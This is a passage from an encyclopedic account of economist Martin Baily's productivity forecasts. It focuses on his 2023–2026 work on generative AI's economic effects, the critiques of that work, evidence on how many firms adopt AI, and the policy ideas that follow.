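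In 2001 Baily's CEA warned that the economy might be moving to a higher level of productivity, with a few years of fast growth followed by a return to the old rate. That is close to what happened. Nine years of growth at 3.26 per cent a year instead of 1.55 per cent left output per hour about 16 per cent higher than it would otherwise have been, a gain that lasted but stopped growing.

The CEA's earlier numerical forecast has therefore held up better than its hope of a lasting change. In 2000 it predicted that productivity would grow by an average of 2.0 per cent a year from 1999 to 2010. Five years at the boom's average rate followed by six at the old rate would average about 2.3 per cent, so the forecast was low enough to hold even though the boom ended. In 2002 Baily expected the underlying rate to remain higher than before 1995, but it did so for only a few years.

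He was still optimistic a decade later. In "U.S. Productivity Growth: An Optimistic Perspective" (2013), Baily, James Manyika and Shalabh Gupta disputed the idea that innovation was running out, and thought the country could return to the kind of growth it had in the 1990s. They expected new technology to benefit advanced manufacturing, and cheap domestic oil and gas to encourage investment. They also saw large opportunities in education, health care, construction and government, where they blamed slow progress on weak incentives and rigid institutions rather than a lack of ideas.

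That return to 1990s growth did not happen in the following decade. TFP in manufacturing was no higher in 2023 than in 2004, and in construction it fell by 0.8 per cent a year, although construction data are poor. These averages include nine years before the earlier paper appeared, but the 2025 paper describes no recovery in manufacturing afterwards. The argument about institutions is harder to judge, because productivity in construction could have stayed low either because there were no opportunities to raise it or because nobody removed the obstacles to using them.

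In "Why Is US Productivity Growth So Slow?" (2016), Baily and Nicholas Montalbano considered several causes of the weakness, including low investment, slower innovation and a decline in the rate at which new firms replaced old ones. This decline fits Baily's earlier finding that shifts of output towards better factories steadily raised productivity. He and his colleagues still take this explanation seriously, and cite evidence that leading firms have continued to improve while others have fallen further behind. If they are right, part of the problem is that good methods now spread more slowly, and new inventions alone would not fix that.

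## What Baily has written about AI since 2023

Baily was writing about digital technology well before generative AI. In a 2013 article, he and James Manyika, then at the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI), asked why disruptive technology was not lifting the economy out of recession. In a 2016 article on Project Syndicate, they argued that the United States stood to gain as flows of data outgrew flows of goods. Baily says he began working on AI itself in 2023, soon after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT.

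### The 2023 forecast

In *Machines of mind*, Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek (2023) expected "tremendous positive productivity effects" from generative AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek are economists who specialise in digital technology and AI. The three first published the article on 5 May as "How generative AI will power the coming productivity boom" and reissued it five days later with a more cautious subtitle, "The case for an AI-powered productivity boom".

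They started from early experiments. Call-centre workers with an AI assistant became 14 per cent more productive, and the least experienced gained over 30 per cent. Programmers and writers finished some tasks in half the time. To extend these results to the whole economy, they separated two channels.

In the first, AI helps people produce more of what they already produce. Here the authors used Hulten's theorem, which holds that in competitive markets, a small productivity gain in one part of the economy raises total productivity by the gain times that part's share. If AI makes cognitive workers 30 per cent more productive over a decade or two, and cognitive work makes up 60 per cent of the economy, total productivity rises by 18 per cent (0.30 × 0.60). The 30 and 60 per cent figures are illustrative assumptions.

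Haskel (2025), in *AI and productivity*, called this calculation "more subtle than you might think". The article bases its 60 per cent share on the pay for cognitive tasks, but all pay is only about 60 per cent of the value that the American economy produces, so the cognitive share must be smaller. If cognitive tasks receive 60 per cent of pay, their share of the economy is 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent, and the immediate gain is 0.30 × 0.36, or about 11 per cent. Output per hour could still rise by 18 per cent in the long run if firms added equipment and software in proportion. The calculation also relies on a theorem about small changes, and a gain of 30 per cent is large. If cognitive work became much cheaper and people bought little more of it, its share of the economy would shrink and the total gain would be lower.

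The second channel is innovation, which the authors considered more important in the end. Cognitive workers also invent things and put inventions to use. If productivity grows by 2 per cent a year and AI makes the work behind that growth 20 per cent more productive, growth rises to 2.4 per cent. The article puts the economy 5 per cent ahead after a decade, but compounding gives (1.024 ÷ 1.02)¹⁰ = 1.04, or 4 per cent. The lead grows to about 8 per cent after 20 years.

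The article's most striking projection, that output would nearly double in 20 years, assumes a much stronger second channel than the worked example does. It combines the 18 per cent gain with growth of 2.5 per cent a year, a full percentage point above the 1.5 per cent baseline, which multiplies output by 1.93 (1.18 × 1.025²⁰). Raising growth by a fifth, as in the worked example, would multiply output by 1.69 (1.18 × 1.018²⁰), compared with 1.35 without AI. Baily and his co-authors offered no calculation to support the full percentage point. They also called a Goldman Sachs estimate of a 7 per cent rise in global output reasonable, though it is well short of 18 per cent.

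Baily and his co-authors expected AI to spread faster than electricity or early computers, because it runs on devices people already own and takes instructions in ordinary language. Firms would still have to invest in new skills and processes first, which can lower measured productivity for a while. Brynjolfsson and others call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Some gains might never show up in the statistics, because statisticians sometimes measure cognitive work by the labour that goes into it, as they once did for banks. Baily and his co-authors called these unmeasured gains "silent productivity growth".

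They expected AI's lasting effects to appear more in wages than in unemployment, since most people need to work whatever the pay. They warned that if AI made the specialised skills of well-paid professionals obsolete, those professionals might lose more income than factory workers had in earlier waves of automation. They also thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could replace people across a wide range of tasks, might make growth rise sharply while the value of labour fell. They mentioned, but did not analyse, the possibility that AGI might pose large risks to humanity "if not aligned with human objectives".

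### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily has done most of his later work on AI with Aidan Kane of Brookings and, from 2025, David Byrne and Paul Soto, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board. In a May 2024 explainer for Brookings, Baily and Kane wrote that most of AI's effects lay ahead and were uncertain. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (2025), Baily, Byrne and colleagues asked what kind of invention generative AI was, because some inventions raise growth for much longer than others.

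The light bulb made work safer and easier, but its direct effect on growth ended once every workplace had one. Suppose an invention raises output per hour by 10 per cent and takes 20 years to spread. Productivity growth is about half a percentage point a year higher for those 20 years, then returns to its old rate, but output per hour stays 10 per cent higher than it would have been without the invention.

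The electric dynamo had a longer effect. Factories had used belts to carry power from a steam engine to their machines. Replacing the belts with wires and motors saved energy, and then let firms rearrange the whole factory. Economists call such an invention a general-purpose technology, meaning one that is widely adopted, keeps improving and prompts further innovations in the industries that use it. Each of those innovations has its own light-bulb effect, and together they can keep growth high for decades.

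The microscope is an invention in the method of invention, meaning that it makes research more productive. It can raise growth for as long as researchers keep finding things with it.

Baily and his co-authors concluded that generative AI has the characteristics of both the dynamo and the microscope. Their best evidence was that the technology keeps improving. In their later figures, a $349 graphics chip could do 0.3 trillion calculations a second in 2007, while a $299 chip could do 15.1 trillion in 2024, so the price of a calculation fell about 98 per cent. They also found many further innovations, such as chat interfaces and AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. They considered wide adoption the hardest criterion to show.

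Their evidence on research was less direct. In data from Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, scientists accounted for 6.4 per cent of requests but only 0.9 per cent of employment. Yet tasks specific to scientific discovery made up 0.9 per cent of requests, so scientists were mostly using Claude for other things. Early versions of the paper cited a study in which AI greatly sped up the discovery of new materials. Baily and his co-authors removed it after the researcher's university questioned whether it was genuine, and they said that credible evidence on the subject was still needed.

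They gave AGI little attention, calling a demonstration that it is feasible "not a particularly interesting exercise for economists". They pointed out that turning lead into gold is also feasible, but far too expensive to be useful. Forecasting productivity requires predicting when a technology will be practical, and such predictions have a poor record. This approach is narrower than the one in *Machines of mind*, though Baily was the only one of them who worked on both.

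They forecast that AI would make a "noteworthy" contribution to productivity, with great uncertainty about its size and timing. *Federal Reserve economists aren't sold* (Lichtenberg, 2025) ran under a headline suggesting that AI might be a one-off invention like the light bulb, nearly the opposite of their conclusion. The American Enterprise Institute (2026) later adopted their three-part comparison in testimony to the Senate.

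### How many firms use AI

Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely between surveys. In *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (spring 2026), Baily, Byrne and colleagues reported that about 17 per cent of American firms in a March 2026 Census Bureau survey used AI. In a McKinsey survey of November 2025, the figure was 88 per cent.

They attributed much of the gap to differences in the samples. The Census Bureau surveys a representative group of 200,000 firms, nearly all of them small, while McKinsey hears mostly from large corporations and does not adjust for this. In 2025, when the Census Bureau's figure was 9 per cent and McKinsey's was 72 per cent, they also cited differences in the questions. The Census Bureau had asked whether a firm used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks, while McKinsey asked about use in any business function, including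 marketing.

Firm size alone probably does not explain the gap. In June 2025 the Census figure was 14.9 per cent even for firms with 250 or more employees, only about five points above the figure for firms with fewer than five. Many of McKinsey's respondents have far more than 250 employees, but the wording of the questions also seems to have mattered a good deal.

Baily has an interest here because he advises MGI. He and his co-authors did not accept the McKinsey figure uncritically, and they also cited a less favourable McKinsey finding that more than 80 per cent of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Surveys of workers also suggest light use. Gallup found that half of American workers had used AI at work by late 2025, but only 13 per cent used it daily.

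Kane and Baily also studied four industries in 2025: information, finance, health care and electricity. Programmers took up AI quickly, and 92 per cent were using it by mid-2023. About a third of electricity companies were testing generative AI in customer service. Hospitals often could not justify AI on financial grounds, and radiologists working with AI sometimes did no better because they could not tell how much to trust it. In December 2025 Baily, Sophia Hart and Melanie Sisson published a case study of GAMECHANGER, a Pentagon system that searches the department's policy documents.

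### Five headwinds

The spring 2026 paper lists five reasons why the gains might be small or late. The first is that firms may not reorganise. Earlier kinds of AI spread mainly among companies that had been digital from the start, which had less to change. The Associated Press quoted Baily on this point in early 2026: "Companies don't change that fast."

The second headwind is that even firms that reorganise need time. Engineers had the transistor and the basic design of the computer by the end of the 1940s, but the productivity surge came about fifty years later. A large gain adds little to annual growth when it is spread over decades.

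Third, companies are building data centres and power stations for demand that may not arrive. The 2025 paper cited the telecommunications boom, after which only about a tenth of long-distance optical fibre in Europe and North America carried any signal. Rugaber (2026), in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact*, reported that Kevin Warsh raised a similar risk in November 2026, that disappointing returns on AI investment could bring down share prices and slow the economy.

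Another headwind is that recent productivity growth already includes the effects of earlier digital technology, such as the machine learning that Amazon and Facebook use. If those effects are fading, generative AI must make up for the loss before growth can rise above its recent rate.

The last concerns science. Researchers disagree about whether AI models form an internal picture of how something works or rely on a large collection of rules of thumb. One team trained a model on moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules. The model made legal moves in situations that were not in its training data, which the team took as evidence of an internal picture. Others thought rules of thumb could explain the result. Baily and his co-authors considered the question crucial, because a system with no grasp of a subject's underlying structure could not state its fundamental laws.

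AI's research results in 2026 have considerably weakened this doubt. AI systems have proved theorems in mathematics and computer science that experts had failed to prove for decades. Whatever happens inside the models, they can produce important new knowledge. A computer can check a proof, but a new drug or material needs experiments, and firms must then turn it into something they can sell. The headwind is therefore now less about whether AI can make discoveries than about how quickly discoveries outside mathematics and computing will raise output. Warsh was hopeful about this too, saying that AI could "supercharge idea generation" and keep growth well above its long-run average.

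### Policy

In their December 2025 paper on productivity policy, Baily and colleagues said they would weigh options without making specific recommendations, but their preferences are fairly clear. They thought the Trump administration's looser rules would help companies develop AI, but warned that "light touch regulation is great until things go wrong". They saw a case for a body that would stop people using AI for crime or other harm. They also favoured rules aimed at particular uses of AI, and firm antitrust enforcement because the cost of computing power and data gives large companies an advantage.

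They expected those large companies to gain most from AI at first. In an MGI study on which Baily was a paid adviser, 5 per cent of the American firms sampled produced 80 per cent of the sample's productivity growth between 2011 and 2019. They cited the government service that has long taught farmers new techniques as an example of how to spread good methods more widely.

For workers who lose their jobs, they discussed more retraining, on which the United States spends less than 0.1 per cent of national output, and health insurance that people could keep when they changed employers. They also suggested granting skilled-work visas to individuals instead of companies, so that immigrants could move to better jobs.

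### Lower forecasts and the evidence so far

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the same theorem as *Machines of mind* but reached a far lower forecast. He estimated that within ten years firms could profitably use AI for tasks making up about 4.6 per cent of the economy, at an average cost saving of about 14.4 per cent. Multiplying these figures gives a rise in TFP of about 0.66 per cent over the decade. The 18 per cent in *Machines of mind* is 27 times as large, mainly because the share of the economy affected is 13 times as large, while the gain within that share is only about twice as large.

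In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula and got a median of 0.68 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, or about 7 per cent over a decade. The formula therefore gives little guidance without good data on how much work AI can do profitably. Acemoglu took the profitable share of tasks from a study of image recognition, and the cost savings from early experiments with writing and call-centre assistants. AI can now do much more than those tools could, so his inputs look too low. His estimate also leaves out scientific discovery, the channel that Baily and his co-authors thought would matter most.

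Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, has a different objection. He argues that lasting growth has come from new products and industries, and that the gains from automating existing work eventually run out. On that view, AI used mainly to cut costs would, like the light bulb, raise growth only temporarily.

At a Federal Reserve conference in November 2026, technology executives reported major productivity gains from AI, according to Brown's *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (2026). Economists at the same event described the use of AI as "wide but shallow" and said the pace of adoption depended on firms, not the technology, according to Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026). The economists' view is close to Baily's view that companies change slowly.

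National statistics do not yet show a clear effect of AI. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, echoed Solow's remark about computers in a comment quoted by Fortune: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data." A Federal Reserve staff paper of November 2026 also found only small effects on productivity so far. That result counts against an immediate boom, but it does not yet show which forecast is right, because early effects would be small if Acemoglu's estimate were correct and also if firms were still making the investments that a later boom would require.
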